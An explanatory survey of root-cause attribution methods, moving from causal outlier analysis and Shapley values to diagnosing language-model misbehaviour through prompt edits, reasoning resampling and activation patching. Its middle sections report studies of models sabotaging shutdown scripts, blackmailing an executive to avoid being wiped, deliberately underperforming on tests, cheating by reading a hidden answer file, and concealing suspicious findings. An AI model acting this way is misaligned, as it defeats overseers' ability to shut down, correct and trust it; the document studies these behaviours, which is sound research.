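Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, take a different approach. Instead of asking which variable had the largest effect, they ask which one behaved abnormally given its own direct causes. Each equation of their structural causal model combines a variable's direct causes $\text{PA}_j$ with a noise term $N_j$:

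$$X_j := f_j(\text{PA}_j, N_j).$$

A variable with an extreme value but ordinary noise has only passed on a deviation from upstream. Extreme noise means that a new deviation began at that variable, either because its mechanism broke or because something unrecorded disturbed it.

Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) show why the most extreme variable may not be the root cause. Let $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and $N$ are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose someone sets $X$ to 2 and $N$ happens to be 1, so $Y$ is 3. Since the standard deviation of $Y$ is $\sqrt{2}$, $Y$ is about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, while $X$ is only 2. Ranking the variables by extremeness puts $Y$ first, although 3 is not an unusual value for $Y$ when $X$ is 2.

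The 2022 method measures how extreme an outcome is by the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least that extreme. It then divides this score among the noise terms using Shapley values. For the example, this takes four probabilities:

| Fixed at its actual value | Probability that $Y$ is at least 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0169 |
| $X$ | 0.159 |
| The noise in $Y$ | 0.0228 |
| Both | 1 |

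The total to divide is $-\log 0.0169 = 4.08$. Fixing $X$ first adds $\log(0.159/0.0169) = 2.24$, and fixing it second adds $\log(1/0.0228) = 3.78$. The share for $X$ is the average, 3.01, which leaves 1.07 for the noise in $Y$. The method therefore attributes about three quarters of the outlier to $X$, the less extreme of the two variables.

The paper illustrates the same point with a hypothetical shopping website. One customer's request is extremely slow, and all four of the site's services are slow in handling it. The method attributes 58% of the delay's extremeness to the web service itself, 40% to the database, and 1% each to the shipping and buying services, which are slow only because they are waiting for the database.

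To use the method, an engineer needs the causal graph, the functions $f_j$ (or enough normal data to estimate them), and a way to recover each noise value from the recorded data. Budhathoki and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations, adding noise of 3 to 5 standard deviations at one to five places upstream of the outcome or at the outcome itself. Given the right graph, the method ranked the causes better than sorting variables by their distance from their means. The researchers then deleted 10%, 20% and 40% of the graph's arrows at random. The rankings got worse each time, though never worse than sorting, because a deviation that a variable inherited along a deleted arrow now looked like the variable's own. The researchers warn against relying on this robustness, and say there is no reason to expect sensible results if the equations have completely the wrong form.

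Even with a correct graph, the estimated equations may be unreliable for the anomalies they are used to explain. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* points out that such methods have to evaluate regression models at values that rarely occur in the data. When a variable has several direct causes, the fault may also be in just one of the links from those causes. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) extends the approach to score the links as well as the variables, provided the graph is known.

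In the duct example, the method would correctly rule out the airflow as the root cause, because the airflow is normal for the fan's speed. But it would wrongly identify the fan speed as the root cause, because the fan is running faster than it usually does at a reading of 250 Pa. The method could trace the fault to the sensor only if the data included the true pressure, perhaps from a second gauge. The reading would then be 50 Pa too low given the true pressure, which is its direct cause.

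### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

Engineers often have no causal graph, so researchers have also tried to improve the Shapley values of a model's inputs. They disagree about how to fill in missing inputs. Using values typical for the known inputs gives *conditional* Shapley values, while filling in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones gives marginal, or *interventional*, Shapley values.

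Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to argue for interventional Shapley values. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. The model outputs the first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Interventional Shapley values give the first input 0.5 and the second 0. Conditional values give each input 0.25. The second input gets half the credit, even though the model ignores it, because knowing it is enough to predict the output.

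They also tested both versions on linear models, where they took the correct contribution of an input to be its coefficient times its deviation from the average. The interventional values came much closer. But for a linear model that formula is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so this result was almost guaranteed, which makes the two-input example the better argument.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to the interventional version because it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. The paper considers interventional values suited to debugging a model, and conditional values suited to measuring how well an input predicts the output.

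The interventional version therefore seems the better choice for someone debugging only the model, but that doesn't mean it finds root causes in the monitored system. Janzing and his co-authors deliberately separate the real quantity from the copy of it that enters the model, and their interventions change only the copy. For example, overwriting the airflow in the data does not slow a fan. Conditional values carry some information about the system because they use the correlations between inputs, but a correlation doesn't show which input causes the other, if either does. In the two-input example, both inputs get 0.25 whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.

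*Causal Shapley Values* offers a third option, which is to fill in the missing inputs according to a causal model and split each input's total effect into direct and indirect parts. An input that acts only through another input can then receive credit. But these values still measure the size of an effect, so a nearer cause can score higher than the root cause.

### Comparing an anomaly with similar normal periods

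Mishra and colleagues developed a conditional method for sensor data that needs no causal graph. To score a sensor, the method searches the records of normal operation for the three stretches most similar to the abnormal one in all the other sensors. It replaces the sensor's abnormal readings with those from each of the three stretches in turn and averages the resulting drops in the anomaly score. The search uses a compressed version of the data because, with dozens of sensors, irrelevant fluctuations dominate the distances between stretches.

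The researchers compared it with other methods on the SWaT attacks and on MSDS, the data from a distributed computing system. These figures are the average share of the true causes that each method put in its top three:

| Method | SWaT (51 variables) | MSDS (10 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional attribution (better variant on each dataset) | 53.7% | 95.6% |
| ShaTS, Shapley values for time series | 39.3% | 91.5% |
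| AERCA, which learns causal links from the data | 29.0% | 90.8% |
| CIRCA, a causal method for online services | 0% | 86.0% |
| RCD, a causal method for online services | 0% | 57.3% |

Two of the three causal methods found nothing on SWaT, so building causal assumptions into a method does not guarantee a better diagnosis. The results for conditional attribution also varied widely across the 36 attacks, which its average does not show. Its top three included every manipulated part in 17 attacks, some of them in 5, and none in 14.

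The same variant found 59.2% of the manipulated parts on SWaT when the stretch was 5 time steps long, and 28.7% when it was 500. One likely reason is that a longer stretch contains more of the plant's response to the attack.

The researchers also tried the method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. It consistently found the sensors whose data they had altered, and engineers agreed with its diagnoses of nearly all the anomalies they reviewed. The altered data are an easy test, though, because the furnace could not respond to changes made only in its records.

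The method depends on the records of normal operation being both normal and varied, and the paper does not test what happens if they aren't. In the duct example, if the sensor was already faulty when the normal data were collected, similar stretches will contain the same wrong reading, so substituting one of them will change nothing. The same happens if the building has only ever run at 250 Pa.

If the normal data cover many pressures and the detector checks whether airflow is four times the sensor reading, replacing either value with one that matches the other ends the alarm. The method therefore ranks the sensor and the airflow equally, as the Shapley calculation did for the same detector. It identifies the relation that broke but can't show which value is wrong.

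### Wrong readings and changed processes

Suhr and colleagues' method, CALI, uses a causal graph to distinguish measurement anomalies, where only the record is wrong, from mechanistic anomalies, where the process itself changed. In a chain $X \to Y \to Z$, the recorded $Y$ might be too low for both $X$ and $Z$. Two separate changes to the process could explain this, but so could a single error in recording $Y$. If $Y$ is too low for $X$ but $Z$ is consistent with the low $Y$, the process that produces $Y$ has probably changed. CALI assumes that faults are rare, so it weighs how well each explanation fits the data against how many faults it requires.

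In data on 5,000 New York taxi trips, CALI flagged a recorded distance of 9.4 miles for a trip lasting 0.2 minutes. Covering that distance would have required more than three times the speed of sound, and the fare and coordinates indicated a very short trip, so the distance was a measurement anomaly. CALI also flagged two fares of exactly $52 as mechanistic anomalies, and $52 turned out to be the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport. A different process had set these fares, as CALI's label implied, but nothing had gone wrong, so finding the origin of an anomaly does not by itself establish a fault.

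CALI does not need clean training data, only data in which most samples are normal. It does need a causal graph, which the user can supply or another algorithm can learn from the data. The researchers measured how errors in the graph affect it on Causal Chambers, a physical test rig whose true graph is known. With that graph, CALI identified 87% of the root causes of medium-strength anomalies and 90% of those of strong ones, when allowed as many guesses as there were causes. The researchers then introduced 20 errors of one kind at a time:

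| Change to the graph | Medium anomalies (percentage points) | Strong anomalies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 arrows added | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| 20 arrows removed | −15.3 | −10.0 |
| 20 arrows reversed | −13.9 | −10.8 |

Extra arrows do little harm, probably because the fitted equations can give an irrelevant cause almost no influence. So an engineer who is unsure whether one variable affects another should include the arrow if its direction is clear.

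Learning the graph from data worked badly on this rig. Only 11% to 14% of the arrows in the learned graphs were correct, and the results were no better when the researchers removed all the anomalies first. For strong anomalies, SHAP applied to an autoencoder, which uses no graph, matched CALI given the true graph and beat CALI given a learned one. The researchers suggest that SHAP did well because no causal chain in the rig has more than two steps, so symptoms appear close to their causes.

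CALI fails in some cases even with a perfect graph. If a variable affects nothing else, no amount of data can distinguish a wrong record of it from a real change in it. The duct is a different exception because its sensor reading feeds back into the system. Suhr and colleagues list such feedback as a violation of CALI's assumptions. CALI would probably classify the sensor error as a change in the process, which would send the technician back to the fan.

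## When a language model misbehaves, which part of its prompt or reasoning is responsible?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. When such a model does something harmful, its reasoning often contains a sentence that seems to admit wrongdoing. That sentence may have caused the harmful act, or it may be another symptom of whatever caused the act.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example, in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview a job applicant. When its reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer was no 99% of the time. But writing that sentence had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

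When a model learns that it is about to be shut down, writes "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and then blackmails the person responsible, the sentence may not have caused the blackmail. The threat of shutdown may have led to the sentence, which then led to the blackmail, or it may have led to both separately, in which case the model would have blackmailed the person even without writing the sentence. An investigator cannot tell which happened by reading the text, but can change the text and see what the model does.

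### Editing the prompt

A prompt test goes as follows:

1. Run the model many times on the original prompt and count how often it misbehaves.
2. Change one element of the prompt and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the edited prompt as many times and compare the two rates.
4. Read the reasoning from the edited runs to check that the model understood the change as intended.

Repeated runs are necessary because the software picks each token partly at random. The margin of error on a rate can reach 22 percentage points with 20 runs, but is at most about 3 with 1,000.

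Editing the prompt is a real intervention, because the investigator controls the prompt completely. The model writes all its reasoning afresh after each edit, so the consequences of the edit can appear, unlike those of a change made only in a plant's records.

### The shutdown dispute

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even after being warned to comply with the shutdown. One explanation is that the models had a drive to survive, and another is that they had two conflicting instructions and no rule for choosing between them.

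Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). In their version, the model fetches each problem by running a command and has to submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, a message warns that the next call will shut down the machine, so obeying means never submitting the answers. They counted a run as compliant only if the model made that call immediately:

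| Version (1,000 runs each) | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

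OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The first row overstates the resistance, because most of the other 93% was not sabotage in Palisade's sense. Typically the model tried to submit early, save its results or read the script. In the second version, some of the remaining failures were more serious, such as attempts to rename a file or make the shutdown script impossible to run. In its reasoning in those runs, the model mentioned finishing the task or saving progress, which suggested the next edit.

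The fourth row is the most informative, because a survival drive should be strongest when the model expects to be wiped. However, part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from a second instruction in the precedence edit, which told the model to keep calling the command. The edit included this because the model sometimes made no call, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. No failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

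A bigger problem is that in 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. If a model doesn't believe it will be wiped, its compliance is weak evidence of what it would do if it did believe this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge this problem. They do not claim to have ruled out self-preservation, but conclude that the set-up is too sensitive to its instructions to provide much evidence for it.

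Palisade largely agrees about the cause. A member of its team replied that the resistance comes substantially from something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade never claimed a general survival motive. The two sides disagree about how much a better instruction helps. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade told models including o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", which reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then ran Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than their own prompts, so two edits with nearly the same meaning can have different effects.

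A Palisade team member pointed out that there are so many possible prompts that someone can always find one that removes a given behaviour. The same objection applies to a prompt that elicits bad behaviour if the researchers searched long enough to find it. Palisade says it found the shutdown result on roughly its second attempt, which makes a lucky find less likely.

A commenter on the DeepMind study offered an explanation that fits the whole table equally well. Almost any task is easier to finish if the model keeps running, so a model may recognise each time that avoiding shutdown is useful, but give more weight to a clear instruction. Nanda replied that a goal that comes from the prompt is much less worrying than one the model brings to every task, because a sentence in the prompt can override it. The commenter thinks this difference matters less than it seems, since models with many different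 goals would all find the same reason to avoid shutdown. More runs of the same test would not settle the disagreement, because both already accept the rates.

### Later shutdown tests

Schlatter and colleagues extended Palisade's test to thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, but argues that most of the other models' results are evidence against widespread resistance. In February 2026, Palisade Research published a version of the test with a robot. In simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The three models that resisted most are now more than a year old, and their successors may resist at different rates.

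Another way to look for a survival drive is to vary whether misbehaving would work. A model that misbehaves to get a result should do so less when the act is bound to fail. *Propensity Inference* (2026) made this kind of change in a range of test environments and found only small effects. It interprets them as some evidence that models respond more to salient features of the story than to consequences, but warns that the models may not have believed what the researchers intended about whether the act would work.

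### When an edit changes the wrong thing

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) found that editing prompts was their most effective tool for explaining odd behaviour in newer open models, but they also describe how such edits can mislead. In one test, DeepSeek R1 read that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted this, partly because the prompt began by saying the user wanted to see whether R1 could be deployed.

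The obvious edit added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, often after acknowledging the new sentence and arguing for underperforming anyway. That result alone might have suggested that confusion was only part of the explanation. A more thorough edit, which removed the confusing phrase and made clear that the user had not meant the model to see the consequences, reduced R1's rate to 4.2%.

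An edit that removes one cause can also introduce another. Kimi K2 Thinking, another open model, had to guess a secret number, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by reading the file containing it. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious test, cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model also became more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. The drop therefore probably understates the effect of the serious framing.

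Some causes have little visible effect until the investigator removes others. Kimi K2.5, a newer model in the same series, was editing a funding email for a company whose product was used to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It warned the investors in 65% of runs. Moving the story to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, a difference within the margin of error. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The country made little difference while other reasons were enough to produce the warning.

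In the arithmetic test, the thorough edit also reduced o3's underperformance from 31.6% to 0%. A companion article, *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, 2026), said that ambiguous instructions fully explained the underperformance. A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 objected, because in those tests o3 often underperformed even without the confusing phrase when a high score would stop its deployment or lead to unlearning, but not when the score had other consequences. One of the article's writers accepted that the wording had been too strong and that these data addressed his main objection. An edit that ends a behaviour shows that the behaviour depended on something the edit changed, but other causes may have been necessary too.

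### Resampling the reasoning

Researchers can test a sentence that the model wrote by deleting it and everything after it, then having the model continue from that point many times. They then compare how often the model misbehaves in these continuations with how often it does when the sentence stays. Macar and colleagues used 100 continuations for each sentence.

This works much like a randomised trial, because chance decides which of several possible sentences comes next. No hidden state carries over from the old sentence to distort the comparison.

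If $S_i$ is the sentence and $T_i$ is its replacement, the basic score is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(\text{outcome} \mid S_i)\,\bigr].$$

The symbol $\not\approx$ means that the replacement has a different meaning. Macar and colleagues use a separate language model to judge this. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical.

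Deleting a sentence once is a weak test of its effect because the model can make the same point again later. Suppose an idea raises the rate of blackmail from 20% to 60%, but the model returns to the idea in 80% of continuations after a deletion. The blackmail rate after the deletion will be $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 52\%$. The deletion therefore lowers the rate by only 8 percentage points, although the idea raised it by 40.

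Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling whenever the idea comes back. The number of attempts needed to keep it out is the sentence's *resilience*. Their stricter importance score uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning can be an unreliable test of whether an idea matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into reasoning that was heading towards blackmail. Handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other runs or other models, had effects close to zero. When they sampled possible next sentences from the model itself and chose ones with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit its own reasoning, so a failed insertion does not show that the idea is unimportant.

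### Do statements about survival cause blackmail?

Macar and colleagues applied these methods to a scenario Anthropic designed, in which a model called Alex manages email at a consulting firm. Alex learns that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four open models, all ending in blackmail, and sorted their sentences by function.

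Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and usually stopped reappearing after one to four attempts. Their importance on the stricter score was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate if blackmail happened about half the time. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one beginning "The most direct approach would be to send Kyle an email", mattered more. Repeated resampling was needed to see this, because the basic score had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

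Using only continuations without the idea could favour runs that were already less inclined to blackmail. But this bias would exaggerate the importance of the survival statements, so it is unlikely to explain why their effect was so small.

The plan sentences may score higher partly because they are closer to the blackmail. They are a good place to interrupt the behaviour, but a high score does not show that they are its root cause.

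The threat of being wiped may still have mattered, because it stayed in the prompt and only the statements about survival were removed. The prompt also told the model to consider what its situation meant for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", which would produce such statements whether or not they affected the decision. Anthropic had earlier edited the prompt to remove the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, and most models still blackmailed when the only remaining threat was replacement. Macar and colleagues call their result suggestive, because a model's internal computation may differ from what it writes.

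Repeating the study on current models may require a new scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried the published blackmail scenario with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the models clearly refused. It ran each model only a few times, but concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

### When no single sentence is responsible

Sometimes the cause is spread across the whole reasoning. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish, and repeated this with more and more sentences.

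The rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually across sentences, so an investigator looking for one dishonest sentence would probably not find it. The hint had slightly changed many small decisions, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning.

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues tested the effects of both the prompt and the reasoning in one case of deception. DeepSeek R1 finds a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, saying that the copy secretly made a maths test easier to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, and to 33.0% when the researchers kept the original note but repeatedly resampled to remove any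 reasoning about the earlier copy. The explicit reasoning therefore seems to account for some of the note's influence but not all of it, although the two changes are not exactly equivalent.

In other systems, the written reasoning has more influence on behavior. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot-control model that reasons in text before it moves. Corrupting the instruction reduced the model's success rate from 97.3% to 11.5%. Substituting the correct reasoning, with the instruction still corrupted, raised it to 59.3%, so the reasoning must have influenced the robot's actions.

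The main drawback of resampling is that it takes a lot of compute, since each sentence needs many new continuations. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one response fixed, changing the prompt, and comparing the probabilities the model gives to each next token. This shows where in the response a hint has an effect, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. But the model cannot write a different response when the text is fixed, so the method is better for finding suspicious passages than for measuring how much they change the final act.

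### The same prompt in different models

Changing the author of the note reduced R1's deception about sixfold, but reduced other models' deception by half at most. DeepSeek v3.2 never warned the investors, while Kimi K2.5 usually did. In the number-guessing test, Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6% of runs, far less often than Kimi K2 Thinking. The models had the same prompt in each case, so the prompt cannot explain the difference between them.

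A prompt test can show that part of a prompt affects how a particular model behaves in a particular setting, but not why the model is disposed to respond to it. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The behaviour therefore depends partly on that knowledge, but the researchers could only suggest possible reasons for it, such as imitation of human loyalty in the training data or a general reluctance to harm others. An investigator would have to examine the model's activations, or the training that produced its weights, to choose between these explanations.

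## What does activation patching measure?

Editing a prompt changes almost everything the model computes afterwards. Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which of those changes affect the output. They run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. This measures how much of the difference between the two prompts reaches the output through that activation. An activation can score highly even if it only passes on a difference that arose earlier in the computation.

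### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. Let $X$ be the treatment, with $x$ for taking the drug and $x^*$ for not taking it. Let $Z$ be the amount of aspirin and $Y$ the patient's recovery. $Z_x$ is the aspirin a patient would take if given the drug, and $Z_{x^*}$ the aspirin they would take without it. Pearl then defines three effects:

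$$\text{Total effect} = \mathbb{E}(Y_x) - \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*})$$

$$\text{Natural direct effect} = \mathbb{E}(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*})$$

$$\text{Natural indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*})$$

For the direct effect, patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, they go without the drug but take the aspirin it would have led them to take.

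The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear model, but may not in other models. For example, a drug might work only in combination with aspirin, and a patient might take aspirin only when taking the drug. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the total effect of the drug is a full recovery, yet its direct and indirect effects are both zero. A component of a network can likewise have no indirect effect and still be necessary.

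Researchers can run a network again with one activation changed, whereas they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early family of language models. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The paper defines the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

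To find a neuron's indirect effect, they used an activation patch, keeping the word "nurse" but giving the neuron the value it has when the word is "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value.

Researchers copied over the attention weights of GPT-2 small's heads on a related set of sentences. Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, because most of the others did little and many worked in the opposite direction. The heads also acted fairly independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect across models and datasets.

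### A patch step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a typical experiment. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know which components handle the landmark:

1. Run the model on the *clean* prompt, about the Colosseum, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the *corrupted* prompt, about the Louvre, and record the output.
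3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run. Let everything after it recompute.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Rome".
5. Repeat this for every other activation of interest.

The usual measure is a difference in *logits*, the raw scores the model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patch recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. In Pearl's terms, the corrupted prompt is $x^*$, the clean prompt is $x$, and the 6 points are the indirect effect through the patched activation.

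The result depends on the choice of prompts. These two differ only in the landmark, so patching will miss a component that detects that the sentence asks for a location, even though the answer depends on that component. The researcher also knows in advance that the difference between the runs began in the words they changed. Patching can only trace the route from those words to the output.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

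A patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the original. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

| The third component needs | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
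|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Behaviour stops |
| Either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A researcher who runs only one of these tests could therefore overlook A completely.

Restoring also favours components near the output. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Breaking either one stops the behaviour, but only restoring the neuron is enough to bring it back, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect. In the extreme case, restoring the vector at the final position after the last layer always restores the clean output in full, whatever produced that vector. Ranking causes by effect size has the same bias, which favoured heart disease over diet in the blood pressure example.

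### When other components compensate

The effect of breaking a component can understate its importance if other components make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because later layers would also lose an input they relied on.

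In one example, disabling the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. Some later layers of neurons, which had been lowering the answer's logit, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, which could have taught it to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the study as finding that compensation offset about 70% of the lost contribution, which would leave about 30% visible.

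When a component is removed, other components can compensate and hide nearly all of the effect. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small correctly adds "Mary". In the *circuit*, or set of components, that researchers have mapped for this task, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing all three changed the logit margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

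Gong and colleagues prove that if a backup does nothing until the main component fails, scores based on each component's behaviour in the intact model may not distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore removes the main components first, then looks for heads whose removal matters more than it did before. It identified the eight backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on knowing which components to remove first.

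Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on when a component is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts were already working against the component before it was removed. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds, so together they add 3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 3. The neuron appears to have made up the other 7, although it follows the same rule as before.

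To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons and measured what later parts of the network contributed. If a part were a backup that switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise at some threshold. Instead, 68 of 81 parts responded roughly linearly, 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach also responded this way, all opposing the signal. This is good evidence against a sudden switch for those parts. However, the main test covered a single task, and the researchers chose the parts for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

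*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response. As the researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and the suppression of copied words nearly disappeared. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups must respond at least partly to other changes that the removal causes.

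On either account, a suspected component may still have caused a behaviour that persists after the component is removed. The duct's controller created a similar problem by keeping the faulty sensor's reading normal.

### Patching two sites on the same path

In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) patches activations from a fine-tuned model into the original model and uses a small example to show why the effects of single patches may not add up. Three variables form a chain, $u \to v \to z$, with $z$ as the output. In the simplest case, $v := u$ and $z := v$, and all three variables are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

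Copying the clean $u$ into the corrupted run changes $v$ to 1 and therefore $z$ to 1. Copying only the clean $v$ also changes $z$ to 1. The two effects sum to 2, but patching both sites at once changes $z$ by only 1, because the patch at $v$ overwrites whatever arrives from $u$. The sum counts the same effect twice, so Asiaee uses single-site scores only to choose candidates, then measures the effect of patching them together.

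The equal scores also give no hint that the change at $v$ came from $u$. They do not even show that the two sites are on the same path. Suppose instead that $u$ and $v$ both receive their values from the prompt, neither affects the other, and the output is whichever is larger, $z := \max(u, v)$. Patching $u$, $v$ or both gives the same results as in the chain. To tell the two arrangements apart, a researcher can patch $u$ while holding $v$ at its corrupted value:

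| Change made to the corrupted run | Change in $z$, chain | Change in $z$, separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| Patch $u$, let $v$ respond | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $v$ | 1 | 1 |
| Patch both | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $u$, hold $v$ at 0 | 0 | 1 |

Holding $v$ fixed measures the direct effect of $u$, the part of its effect that does not pass through $v$. In the chain, $u$ has no direct effect, so $v$ only passes on what it receives from $u$ and cannot be the root cause. Similarly, correcting the pressure sensor in the duct returns the airflow to normal unless someone holds the fan at its high speed.

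This test compares only the two chosen sites. $u$ may itself be passing on something from an earlier layer, so the researcher has to repeat the test further upstream. In a real network, a component can have both direct and indirect effects. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend *path patching*, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other inputs unchanged. It can distinguish a head that acts only through a later component from one that acts directly while the later component amplifies or dampens its effect.

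### Interactions that single patches miss

Suppose that patching one head changes a logit difference by 0.5. Would it still do so if an earlier head had also changed? Patching one site at a time may be unable to answer this, according to Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

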